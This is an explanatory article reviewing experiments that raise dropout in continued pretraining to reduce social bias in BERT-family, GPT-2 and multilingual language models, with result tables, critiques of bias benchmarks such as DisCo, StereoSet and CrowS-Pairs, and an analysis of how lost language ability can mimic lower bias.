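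They built their similarity measure from STS-B, a benchmark on which a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. After fine-tuning, the model compares "A man is walking" with "A nurse is walking", and then "A woman is walking" with the same nurse sentence. The two ratings should be equal because the nurse's gender isn't specified. For example, if the ratings were 2.0 and 2.6, the difference for "nurse" would be 0.6. They repeated this with many templates and all 60 occupations. The score is the correlation between these differences and the share of women in each occupation, so it has the same limitation as the WinoGender score.

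DisCo, short for Discovery of Correlations, needs no fine-tuning. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a survey of bias measures, accordingly lists it as an intrinsic measure and the STS-B test as an extrinsic one (*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021)). It works as follows:

1. The tester takes 14 templates, such as "PERSON likes to BLANK" and "PERSON studied BLANK at college".
2. The tester fills the first slot from a list of gendered words. One version of DisCo uses first names for which over 80 per cent of the people in US Social Security records have the same gender. The other uses nouns, such as "the poetess".
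3. For every name or noun, the model supplies its three most probable words for the blank.
4. A chi-squared test checks whether each supplied word turns up equally often for the two genders.
5. The score is the number of words that fail this test, averaged over the templates.

Suppose the list has 100 female and 100 male names, and "art" is among the top three guesses for 60 of the female names and 35 of the male ones. If "art" had no link to gender, we would expect about 47.5 of each. The chi-squared statistic is 12.5, and chance would produce a value at least this large about four times in 10,000. Because DisCo involves many tests, Webster and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the threshold would be 0.0005, and "art" would still count as linked to gender. If the split were 55 to 40, the probability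 would be about 0.03, and "art" would not count at all.

DisCo does not require anyone to decide in advance which associations to look for. In the released models, it picked out "art" and "music" among subjects of study, and "play", "cook" and "read" among activities. However, it does not separate stereotypes from legitimate links. If a model offered "pregnant" mainly for women's names, that would raise the score as much as "cook" would. To check whether chance could explain the scores, Webster and colleagues sorted the names and nouns into random groups instead of by gender, and the score was always 0.0 or 0.1.

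Bias scores from templates can depend heavily on wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier work without changing their meaning, and the resulting changes in bias scores ranged from an 81 per cent fall to a 162 per cent rise. Webster and colleagues used the same templates before and after treatment, so wording alone cannot account for an improvement. But the size of the change, and perhaps its direction, might differ with other templates.

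### The extra training

For BERT Large, the researchers started from the released model and continued pretraining for 100,000 steps on a random sample of English Wikipedia. They tried all nine combinations of attention dropout and hidden dropout at rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Correlations were lowest with attention dropout at 0.15 and hidden dropout at 0.20. The extra training took three and a half hours on Google's specialised chips.

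ALBERT Large had no dropout in its released form, so the experiment used lower rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The best result came with both kinds of dropout at 0.05.

They chose these settings based on correlation scores and did not publish scores for a BERT given the same extra training at the ordinary dropout rate of 0.10, so the published figures cannot isolate the effect of dropout.

The table shows their results for both models. The ± figures are standard deviations over five task-training runs with different random starts. Accuracy on STS-B is the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and people's.

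| Measure | BERT, released | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT, released | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference r | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.12 |
| STS-B r | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| Bias in Bios slope | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
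| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| DisCo, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Coreference F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| STS-B accuracy | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

### BERT: lower correlations at a cost

With more dropout, BERT's coreference correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10, a much larger change than the variation between repetitions. The STS-B correlation fell less, from 0.56 to 0.43. On DisCo with names, the average number of gender-linked words per template fell from 3.4 to 0.7 across the 14 templates. With nouns, it fell from 1.0 to 0.0, no higher than for random groups.

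Dropout left the Bias in Bios slope at 0.29. If the true positive rates and the share of women are both expressed as fractions, this slope means that the gap between men's and women's rates shifts by about 23 percentage points from an occupation with 10 per cent women to one with 90 per cent. Webster and colleagues caution against reading much into the lack of change, because they found wrong labels in the data. Still, Bias in Bios is the only one of their four measures that uses real text and resembles a decision about people.

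The treatment also lowered coreference F1 from 0.93 to 0.88, the same score as BERT Small, a model with less than a tenth as many parameters. But BERT Small showed far more gendered correlation than the dropout model, with a coreference correlation of 0.28 and a DisCo score of 3.2 with names. This is some evidence that lost ability does not fully explain the dropout model's weaker gendered correlation, but it is limited because a small model and a large model trained under heavy noise may be weak in different ways.

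STS-B accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Webster and colleagues do not consider this loss significant, but such a wide spread suggests training sometimes failed. Four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.54 would give almost exactly these figures. An engineer could discard a failed run and try again, though the released model did not show this instability.

Accuracy on Bias in Bios did not change. A likely reason is that fine-tuning for that task can adjust the whole network and repair some of the damage. In the coreference test, the pretrained network stays fixed, so the small network on top can use only the information that is left.

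### ALBERT: a mixed result

ALBERT's coreference correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.21 and its STS-B correlation from 0.64 to 0.51, while accuracy on each task fell by only about one point. This is a better trade-off than BERT's. Webster and colleagues write that the correlations fell on every measure except DisCo, but the Bias in Bios slope did not fall either, staying at 0.36.

ALBERT's DisCo score rose from 3.1 to 3.9 with names and from 0.0 to 0.4 with nouns. The paper doesn't explain the rise. If dropout reduced bias in the tasks by removing gender associations from the pretrained model, DisCo should have fallen along with the other two scores, as it did in BERT. In ALBERT, the pretrained model's top guesses became more closely linked to gender, while the models trained for tasks relied less on employment patterns. DisCo counts only the top three guesses, so the associations may have weakened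 further down the list, but the published results don't show that they did.

### Comparison with CDA

Neither dropout nor CDA was better on every measure. In BERT, dropout gave a lower coreference correlation than CDA (0.10 against 0.25), but CDA gave a lower STS-B correlation (0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.21, against 0.43). In ALBERT, CDA did better on both. CDA also preserved accuracy better in BERT, but it did not improve the Bias in Bios slope in either model.

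The dropout and CDA models also differed in their training length, training text and starting point. Webster and colleagues applied dropout to a finished model for 100,000 steps, but they trained the CDA version of BERT from scratch for a million steps, which took 36 hours on the same hardware. According to FairNLP, the team that described these models on the sharing site Hugging Face, the CDA model learned from Wikipedia alone, whereas the original BERT had also learned from a large collection of books. The dropout model started with the associations that the original had learned, while the CDA model trained on text with swapped gender words from its first step. The CDA model still learned strong associations between names and gender, as its DisCo score of 3.1 shows.

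*The MultiBERTs* provides the missing comparison for CDA, though it has no dropout condition. Its Google team trained 25 copies of BERT Base that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text. Their average correlation on WinoGender was 0.42. It fell to 0.26 after 50,000 further steps with CDA, and 25 models trained with CDA from scratch averaged 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Continued pretraining achieved about 70 per cent of the reduction seen with CDA from scratch, using a small fraction of the training. CDA would therefore probably have remained a serious competitor to dropout if Webster and colleagues had applied both the same way. The copies trained without CDA ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, which makes any comparison between two separately trained models uncertain.

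The same study also found that when CDA lowered the correlation in the 25 copies of BERT, the models did not get better at finding the right person in the WinoGender sentences. They got 62.6 per cent of the sentences right before CDA and 62.3 per cent after. In a post for Google's research blog, *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*, Webster (2020) writes that a score of zero suggests the model is using other information, such as sentence structure, and that more dropout improved how the models reason about the WinoGender sentences. But Webster and colleagues published accuracy only on OntoNotes and not on the WinoGender sentences, so it is unclear whether dropout did any better than CDA.

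### The case for a method without a word list

Dropout's clearest advantage over CDA in these results was in reducing bias associated with names. The word list for CDA contained pairs such as "man" and "woman" but no first names. In BERT, CDA reduced DisCo from 1.0 to 0.1 with nouns but only from 3.4 to 3.1 with names, while dropout reduced both. Google PAIR's 2021 interactive explainer, *What Have Language Models Learned?*, describes the same limitation. The CDA model gave "he" and "she" equal probability for nurses and doctors but linked masculine names with doctors almost as strongly as the original BERT did.

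Webster and colleagues then tested how far CDA's effect extends beyond its list. They took a version of BERT Large that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters and continued its pretraining for 100,000 steps, replacing only names that begin with A to M. The replacement name had the same gender as the original, the opposite gender or a random gender.

| DisCo score | Before | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
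| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names A–M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Nouns | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Random replacement had the largest effect, and some of it carried over to names and nouns that the program had never replaced. The researchers concluded that CDA weakens links between a sentence and some concept of gender, not just links to individual names. The carry-over was modest, though, with the score falling by 69 per cent for names on the list and 20 per cent for those outside it.

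Same-gender replacement, such as exchanging one woman's name for another, leaves the gender pattern of the text intact, so for the unlisted names and the nouns it comes close to plain extra training. The DisCo scores for those names and nouns did not fall, which makes it less likely that extra training on Wikipedia alone caused the drop in DisCo that BERT showed with more dropout. However, the two experiments used different versions of BERT, and the comparison does not cover the coreference or STS-B scores.

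Webster and colleagues therefore argue for general methods such as dropout, which need no list and so might weaken correlations that nobody knew about when the model was built. They also found lower correlations after training for a task, and hoped that developers could treat a model once and have every later use benefit. They measured only gender, so their experiment did not test whether dropout would do the same for race, religion or an association nobody has noticed, though that was a reasonable conjecture in 2020.

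### The advice to keep dropout

Webster and colleagues advised measuring unintended correlations as well as accuracy, and choosing the training settings that give the fewest such correlations at the accuracy a task requires. Their example is an application that handles texts about people in unexpected occupations, such as male nurses, where a low WinoGender score might matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

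Webster and colleagues also advised developers to keep dropout, contrary to the reasoning in *ALBERT* (2019). ALBERT's developers had removed it because their largest models still did not overfit after a million training steps. This raised the largest model's average score on five language tests from 90.4 to 90.7. Webster and colleagues replied that standard accuracy tests can miss a model's reliance on unintended correlations, so a setting that looks useless or slightly harmful on those tests may still be worth keeping.

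Their evidence for this advice is indirect. They added dropout to finished models for a short time, rather than training two otherwise identical models from the start, one with dropout and one without. Comparing the released ALBERT and BERT models can't establish dropout's effect either, because they differ in many other ways. ALBERT Base, trained without dropout, had a lower coreference correlation than BERT Base, trained with it (0.28 against 0.43), but ALBERT Large had a higher correlation than BERT Large (0.50 against 0.37).

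Most developers of large models have since moved away from dropout, and Liu and colleagues recommend omitting it in single-pass pretraining. But they did not measure gendered correlations, so their results show a drawback of the 2020 advice without refuting the reason for it.

### The Zari models

On 23 October 2020, Google released dropout and CDA versions of both BERT and ALBERT under the name Zari, after an Afghan Muppet created to show that a little girl could do as much as anyone else. According to their descriptions, the dropout versions, FairNLP's *BERT Large Uncased (dropout)* and FairNLP's *ALBERT Large (dropout)*, were pretrained further on Wikipedia at an increased dropout rate. The descriptions omit the rate, which is in the paper.

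The release lets other researchers apply measures that Webster and colleagues did not use. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) did so with the two CDA models and found that the models still held considerable gender information. They did not examine the dropout versions.

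## Tests on other models, biases and languages

Meade and colleagues tested elevated dropout against racial and religious bias as well as gender bias. They also applied it to RoBERTa and GPT-2, which Webster and colleagues had not done. Other researchers have since tried it on multilingual models and a Maltese model. Most of these tests gave weaker or less consistent results than the 2020 experiment on BERT.

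### Four models and three kinds of bias

Meade and colleagues continued pretraining the base versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and the small version of GPT-2, each for 2,000 steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia, with 512 sequences per step. For BERT and RoBERTa, they used a hidden dropout rate of 0.20 and an attention dropout rate of 0.15, which had worked best for BERT Large in 2020. They used 0.05 for both rates in ALBERT, also as in 2020, and 0.15 throughout GPT-2.

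CDA needs a separate training run for each kind of bias, but dropout does not. Each dropout model has the same language modelling score in the gender, race and religion results, so the same copy was evidently tested for all three.

For gender bias in BERT, dropout appeared to do harm on SEAT, make no difference on StereoSet and help a little on CrowS-Pairs. The average SEAT effect size rose from 0.620 to 0.765, and the association became stronger on all six tests behind that average. The StereoSet stereotype score was 60.28 before and 60.27 after (the mean of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.55). The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.25 to 55.34, a net change of five out of 262 sentence pairs.

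The table gives the scores before and after treatment for all four models. The StereoSet figures after treatment are means of three runs, and "same" marks a change no larger than the standard deviation across those runs. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, "better" means closer to 50.

| Bias | Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | BERT | 0.620 → 0.765, worse | 60.28 → 60.27, same | 57.25 → 55.34, better |
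| Gender | RoBERTa | 0.940 → 1.074, worse | 66.32 → 66.24, same | 60.15 → 59.39, better |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.476, worse | 62.65 → 63.06, worse | 56.87 → 57.63, worse |
| Gender | ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.697, worse | 59.93 → 57.35, better | 48.09 → 51.53, better |
| Race | BERT | 0.620 → 0.554, better | 57.03 → 56.96, same | 62.33 → 59.03, better |
| Race | RoBERTa | 0.307 → 0.383, worse | 61.67 → 60.49, better | 63.57 → 62.40, better |
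| Race | GPT-2 | 0.448 → 0.162, better | 58.90 → 57.49, better | 59.69 → 60.47, worse |
| Race | ALBERT | 0.552 → 0.660, worse | 57.51 → 51.63, better | 62.52 → 48.54, better |
| Religion | BERT | 0.492 → 0.377, better | 59.70 → 59.72, same | 62.86 → 55.24, better |
| Religion | RoBERTa | 0.127 → 0.167, worse | 64.28 → 62.53, better | 60.00 → 57.14, better |
| Religion | GPT-2 | 0.376 → 0.134, better | 63.26 → 64.28, worse | 62.86 → 52.38, better |
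| Religion | ALBERT | 0.431 → 0.412, better | 60.32 → 54.71, better | 60.00 → 42.86, better |

ALBERT's StereoSet scores improved the most, but ALBERT also lost much of its language ability, so its rows are poor evidence that the bias itself shrank. For the other three models, no row shows a clear improvement on all three measures. BERT's row for race comes closest, but its StereoSet score changed by only 0.07 points.

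Excluding ALBERT, dropout improved two of the nine scores for gender and six of nine each for race and religion. It did worst on gender, the one bias for which Webster and colleagues had evidence that it works. The results for race and religion give some support to the idea that a method that targets no particular bias can reduce biases other than gender, though some of the larger changes come from very few items. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs on religion, so GPT-2's fall of more than ten points amounts to 11 pairs. Meade and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs alone.

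GPT-2 became worse on all three measures of gender bias after the dropout training. The released model had shown no statistically significant gender association on any of SEAT's six tests, but the retrained model showed three. Meade and colleagues see the initial result as a reason to doubt SEAT, since the other two benchmarks do detect gender bias in GPT-2. If they are right, the new associations may already have been in the released model in a form that SEAT could not detect. Dropout also may not be responsible for the change, because CDA produced nearly the same one.

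The same survey covers three other methods, including SentenceDebias and iterative nullspace projection (INLP). SentenceDebias finds the main direction along which a model's vectors differ between male and female versions of the same sentences, then subtracts it. INLP trains a series of classifiers to detect gendered words and removes the information each one used. SentenceDebias lowered BERT's average SEAT effect for gender to 0.434 and INLP lowered it to 0.204, while dropout and CDA both raised it. Meade and colleagues suggest that SentenceDebias and INLP do better because they try to remove all gender information.

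The most consistent method was Self-Debias, which does not change the model's parameters. It finds the words a model would favour after a prompt introducing discriminatory text, and makes those words less likely. Unlike dropout, it moved BERT's and GPT-2's scores closer to 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for all three kinds of bias.

### A Maltese model

Dropout ought to be most useful in languages where swapping words is difficult, because it doesn't require changing the training text. In Maltese, verbs and other words have to agree with a noun's gender, so replacing the noun alone can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, translated and corrected a list of 193 word pairs for CDA. They checked 200 of the sentences their program had altered and found grammatical errors in 25.5 per cent.

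They tested both methods on BERTu, a BERT trained on Maltese, and on mBERTu, a multilingual BERT with further training on Maltese. For comparison, they also applied the methods to the ordinary English BERT and the original multilingual BERT (mBERT), and tested both in English. They tried several dropout rates and found very little difference between them. For both Maltese models, the best setting was again 0.20 for hidden dropout and 0.15 for attention dropout.

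| Model | CrowS-Pairs | Distance from 50 | Average SEAT effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 60.50 → 57.15 | 10.50 → 7.15 | 0.620 → 0.538 |
| mBERT | 52.53 → 46.88 | 2.53 → 3.12 | 1.030 → 0.314 |
| BERTu | 55.40 → 53.92 | 5.40 → 3.92 | 0.530 → 0.737 |
| mBERTu | 51.20 → 50.16 | 1.20 → 0.16 | 0.540 → 0.345 |

The target score on CrowS-Pairs is 50. Treatment moved mBERT's score from above 50 to below it, leaving it slightly further from the target than before. Galea and Borg count mBERT as a success on both CrowS-Pairs and SEAT because they treat any fall in the CrowS-Pairs score as an improvement. mBERT's SEAT effect did fall by more than two thirds, the largest change in the table.

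BERTu's CrowS-Pairs score improved by about a point and a half, but its SEAT effect rose by 39 per cent, indicating more bias. This may be partly because the measures cover different kinds of bias. The SEAT tests here concern gender, whereas the CrowS-Pairs scores seem to cover all nine kinds of bias in the benchmark, since BERT's starting score of 60.50 matches the figure its creators published for the full set. A small fall in the overall score could therefore come from age or religion rather than gender.

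CDA did better than dropout on BERTu despite the grammatical errors, bringing the CrowS-Pairs score to 49.19 and the SEAT effect to 0.460. Galea and Borg conclude that CDA was the most effective method they tried for Maltese and that dropout mainly helped the multilingual models. They did not measure the models' language ability after treatment, so lost ability could account for some of the gains.

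The English BERT result is difficult to reconcile with the earlier survey. Both groups started from an average SEAT effect of 0.620, which rose to 0.765 for Meade and colleagues but fell to 0.538 for Galea and Borg. Neither figure comes with a measure of how much SEAT varies between training runs, so it is hard to say whether the difference is more than chance.

### Training in one language, testing in another

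A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so dropout training in English might also reduce bias in French. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues tested this with mBERT in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). They trained it with dropout on a tenth of Wikipedia in English, French, German or Dutch, three times for each language. They then scored every version in all four languages on translated CrowS-Pairs items about gender, race and religion. The table shows the average distance from 50, so lower is better.

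| Language of dropout training | Tested in English | Tested in French | Tested in German | Tested in Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (released mBERT) | 6.11 | 11.11 | 9.33 | 17.66 |
| English | 8.70 | 9.44 | 9.75 | 17.40 |
| French | 9.07 | 10.74 | 6.09 | 12.94 |
| German | 8.43 | 7.13 | 6.01 | 16.65 |
| Dutch | 7.50 | 9.17 | 5.37 | 14.41 |

Averaged over all 16 combinations, dropout reduced the distance by about 10 per cent, SentenceDebias reduced it by 13 per cent, and CDA left it almost unchanged. But every dropout version scored worse than the released model when tested in English, the language that had started closest to 50. Training in English, the usual choice in this field, made the average over the four test languages slightly worse. The gains came from training in the other three languages, above all Dutch.

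Reusens and colleagues explain the poor English results as overcompensation, meaning that a treatment pushes a nearly balanced model past 50. That fits race, where the English score went from 44.17 to 39.17 after English training. It does not fit gender in French, where the released model was almost perfectly balanced at 50.83 and dropout training in English moved it to 60.83, towards the stereotype. Training in each of the other languages also raised the score, by three to five points. The French average still improved because the scores for race and religion fell by about eight points each.

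These scores come from three random samples of 40 sentence pairs for each kind of bias, so the ten-point rise is about four pairs per sample. The samples are too small to establish that dropout harms French in particular, but they do show that an average over several biases can improve while one of them gets worse.

Reusens and colleagues suggest that training in Dutch worked best because mBERT had been pretrained on less Dutch than on the other languages tested, so it learned both the language and unbiased associations from the extra text. If so, some of the benefit came from the additional Dutch text rather than from dropout.

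Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, extended the idea to languages less closely related to English. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on 514,084 English Wikipedia articles with the usual dropout rates of 0.20 and 0.15. They tested it on 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items that they had machine-translated into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai.

| Reduction in bias score | English | Chinese | Russian | Thai | Indonesian |
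| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | 9.55% | 2.67% | 4.96% | 4.61% | 5.13% |
| CDA | 12.69% | 5.29% | 6.30% | 3.86% | 5.06% |
| SentenceDebias | 22.42% | 37.96% | 23.86% | 34.33% | 22.93% |

Dropout lowered the score in all five languages, which makes this the most uniform result in its favour since 2020. But the score differs from the ones described so far. Zhou and Lu did not count how often the model prefers the stereotype. They took the gap between the model's scores for the two sentences in each pair and divided the average gap by the average size of the sentence scores:

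$$\text{NBS} = \frac{\text{average of } |PS(s) - PS(\bar{s})|}{W}$$

Here PS is the sum of log probabilities that CrowS-Pairs uses, s and s̄ are the original and altered sentences, and W is the average size of PS over all sentences and languages.

This score falls when a strong preference weakens, a change that the ordinary CrowS-Pairs percentage doesn't capture. However, taking the absolute value discards the direction of the preference. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly opposes it in the other half would have a high bias score, despite an ideal score of 50 on the ordinary CrowS-Pairs measure.

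Dividing by W can also make a model look less biased when it has only become less accurate. Log probabilities are negative, and they move further from zero as a model gets worse at predicting words. If dropout damaged the model's predictions, W would grow and the bias score would fall even if the gaps stayed the same. Zhou and Lu noticed that another model, Qwen 2.5, had a low bias score in Thai because it barely handles the language. They did not publish a measure of XLM-RoBERTa's language ability after treatment, so the reduction of 3 to 10 per cent in its score could reflect a small drop in bias or slightly worse predictions.

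### Small models trained on little text

Trhlik and colleagues compared dropout with other debiasing methods on BERT and on two BabyLMs, which are small BERT-like models trained on only about 100 million words. They wanted to test whether the BabyLMs respond to debiasing as BERT does. Their bias score averaged results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and a second score averaged results on three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

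Pretraining of all three models continued on a small Wikipedia data set, with more dropout than before. In a chart of the results, dropout reduced bias less than the other methods that retrain the whole model: CDA, a variant of CDA that replaces the original sentences, and a training objective that penalises stereotyped pronoun choices. That objective caused the largest drops in both bias and ability.

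A weak effect is roughly what the earlier survey suggested. The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs changes that Meade and colleagues found for BERT and gender average to a fall of about one point. The weakness is not peculiar to BERT, since the two BabyLM models, which had a modified design and a different training corpus, behaved similarly. But neither StereoSet nor CrowS-Pairs overlaps with the measures on which dropout had done well in 2020.

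### Why the results differ from 2020

Webster and colleagues reported large reductions in bias for BERT, but Meade and colleagues found little change at the same dropout rates. The two experiments differed in training length, model size and the measures used.

Training lasted 100,000 steps in one case and 2,000 in the other. Raising the dropout rate immediately changes what training rewards, but the parameters adjust gradually, and 2,000 steps may have been too few to weaken BERT's associations. Still, 2,000 steps were enough to quadruple GPT-2's SEAT effect for gender.

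The Maltese study slightly supports longer training as the explanation. The SEAT effect fell in Galea and Borg's English BERT, which trained for about 8,000 steps of 256 sentences each if they used their CDA settings for dropout too. But they also used different text, and single sentences may be much shorter than the sequences in the other experiment. Testing this explanation would require training a model at fixed dropout rates for different lengths of time and tracking its bias scores, which none of these groups did.

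The effect of model size is also untested. Webster and colleagues treated BERT Large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, the model Meade and colleagues used. Before treatment, BERT Base had a higher coreference correlation and a higher DisCo score with names than BERT Large, so the smaller model did not have less bias to lose. There is also no obvious reason why dropout should work better on a larger network. A larger network has more room for redundant copies of an association, so dropout should have a smaller effect on BERT Large, but the two experiments found a larger one.

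The effect of the choice of measures has been at least partly tested. The two groups had no bias measure in common, and several results show that the choice of measure alone can determine whether the same model appears more or less biased after treatment. BERT's SEAT effect for gender rose while its CrowS-Pairs score fell. In the 2020 experiment, ALBERT's coreference correlation fell by more than half while its DisCo score rose. In each case, the model, dropout rates and length of training were the same for both measures, so they can't explain the disagreement.

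DisCo and StereoSet could also plausibly diverge in BERT if heavy dropout made it fall back on the same few common words for everyone. The DisCo score would then drop sharply, because it counts only the top three guesses, but BERT's preference between StereoSet's two fillers could stay the same further down the list. Nobody has shown that this happened.

The difference in measures is therefore the best-supported of the three explanations, though the other two remain possible. Google released the treated BERT Large, so researchers can check this directly by running SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on it. If these tests also showed clear improvement, the difference in measures could not be the whole explanation, and training length or size would probably matter. If they showed none, the difference in measures would be enough to explain the conflict.

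### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have published a test of elevated dropout as a bias remedy in a current large language model. BERT Large, from 2018, is the largest model in the experiments described so far. The survey *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) includes dropout among its methods, but its evidence is the 2020 experiment on BERT and ALBERT. *FairPy* (Viswanath and Zhang, 2023) presents a software toolkit with dropout as a ready-made option, but the toolkit supports only GPT-2, BERT and other models of that generation.

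Zhou and Lu measured bias in three newer left-to-right models, using versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 with a billion parameters or fewer. However, they applied dropout only to XLM-RoBERTa, which they chose because its bias was high and differed greatly between English and the other languages. They list debiasing methods designed for left-to-right models as future work.

The closest available evidence therefore comes from GPT-2, the only left-to-right model among those treated, and all its gender scores got worse. GPT-2 is a weak guide to current models, since it is far smaller and its developers trained it with dropout from the start. Results from BabyLMs would not be enough either. Trhlik and colleagues write that masked models cannot replace large left-to-right ones, and that even a promising result from a small model needs checking on a larger one.

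## How a weaker model can score as less biased

ALBERT's large improvement on StereoSet came with a large loss of language ability. The loss may explain much of the improvement, because a weaker model gives less consistent answers, and StereoSet scores inconsistent answers as unbiased.

### Guessing and the neutral score

Since random guessing gives a perfect stereotype score, Meade and colleagues warn that a debiased model may improve its score just by becoming a worse language model. CrowS-Pairs has the same weakness, and so do several of the 2020 measures. If a model linked pronouns to people at random, its choices would correlate with employment figures only by chance. A classifier that assigned occupations at random would recognise male and female surgeons equally rarely.

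*TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in its comparison of debiasing methods, which includes FairFil, a filter applied to a finished model's representations. BERT with FairFil has a nearly perfect gender stereotype score of 50.93, but its language modelling score is 44.85, which is worse than random guessing.

The way a test is run can also lower both a model's language modelling score and its measured bias. On StereoSet's single-sentence items, Nadeem and colleagues gave RoBERTa Base a language modelling score of 71.9 and a stereotype score of 53.6, one of the lowest in their study. Meade and colleagues later tested the same released model and got a language modelling score of 88.9, with stereotype scores between 61.7 and 66.3 for the three kinds of bias. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the testing procedure.

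A score near 50 can also mean that a model never learned the stereotype. Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *AmchiBias*, tested five multilingual models on 313 sentence pairs about social groups in the Indian state of Goa. Most of the models showed strong stereotypes in English, but their scores were close to chance in Konkani, the local language. The general multilingual models did not understand Konkani well enough to have a preference. For the models built for Indian languages, the researchers instead attribute the scores to a lack of knowledge about Goan society. Only this lack of social knowledge resembles an absence of bias, and the stereotype score alone doesn't distinguish it from poor language comprehension.

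### ALBERT on StereoSet

Meade and colleagues report a main run for each model as well as averages over three runs. In ALBERT's main run, the stereotype score for race fell from 57.51 to 51.98, almost three quarters of the way to the target. But the language modelling score fell from 89.77 to 77.05, so ALBERT went from preferring the unrelated filler in about 10 of every 100 comparisons to preferring it in about 23. The combined score, ICAT, was

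$$89.77 \times \frac{42.49}{50} = 76.3 \ \text{ before, and } \ 77.05 \times \frac{48.02}{50} = 74.0 \ \text{ after.}$$

By this standard, the treatment made ALBERT slightly worse on race, where its stereotype score had improved most. Its result on the same calculation fell from 71.9 to 64.1 for gender and from 71.2 to 66.0 for religion.

Dropout may not be the main cause of the lower language modelling score. CDA, with the same number of extra training steps, also reduced it, to between 75.9 and 79.1, depending on which group's words the program swapped. Something in the extra training may have damaged ALBERT.

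### How much of the fall guessing could explain

A simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose that ALBERT knows enough to make an informed choice in a share k of comparisons and guesses in the rest. When it is informed, it never prefers the unrelated filler, and when it guesses, it is right half the time. With the language modelling score (LM) written as a fraction,

$$\text{LM} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2\,\text{LM} - 1$$

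Over three runs, ALBERT's average language modelling score after dropout was 77.51. The informed share therefore fell from 0.795 to 0.550.

Now let s be the percentage of informed choices that favour the stereotype. Guesses split evenly, so the stereotype score (SS) is

$$\text{SS} = k\,s + (1-k)\times 50, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{SS} - 50 = k\,(s - 50)$$

If dropout leaves s unchanged, the score's distance from 50 shrinks in proportion to k, to 69 per cent (0.550/0.795) of its original value. ALBERT's gender score started 9.93 points above 50, so guessing alone would bring it to about 6.9 points above.

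| Bias | Before | Predicted from guessing alone | Observed, mean of three runs | Share of the fall explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 59.93 | 56.9 | 57.35 ± 0.91 | All |
| Race | 57.51 | 55.2 | 51.63 ± 0.42 | 39% |
| Religion | 60.32 | 57.1 | 54.71 ± 2.11 | 57% |

This estimate shows no sign that dropout weakened ALBERT's gender stereotypes, since the gender score fell slightly less than it would from guessing alone. For religion, the predicted and actual scores differ by only a little more than the standard deviation across runs. For race, they differ by 3.6 points, far more than the variation between runs, so something other than guessing probably contributed.

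These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation relies on strong assumptions. It applies one language modelling score, measured on the whole test set, to all three kinds of bias. It also assumes that ALBERT lost stereotyped and anti-stereotyped preferences at the same rate. If stereotypes are among the associations a model learns best, they might outlast the rest, and the calculation would exaggerate the effect of guessing.

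The most doubtful assumption is that both comparisons need the same knowledge. Rejecting "fish" in a sentence about what girls are like is easier than consistently preferring either "soft" or "determined". A damaged model might lose the finer preference first, and its stereotype score would then fall further than predicted. The unexplained part of the fall in the stereotype score for race therefore doesn't prove that ALBERT became less biased.

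For the other three models, extra guessing should barely change the bias scores. The informed share fell only from 0.683 to 0.663 in BERT, from 0.820 to 0.809 in GPT-2 and from 0.779 to 0.777 in RoBERTa. This small loss of ability can't explain why the race scores of RoBERTa and GPT-2 fell by more than a point each.

### Grammar and other tasks

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the treated models on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. In one task, CoLA, the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The CoLA score is the correlation between the model's classifications and the correct answers, multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores about 0. Each figure is the mean of three fine-tuning runs.

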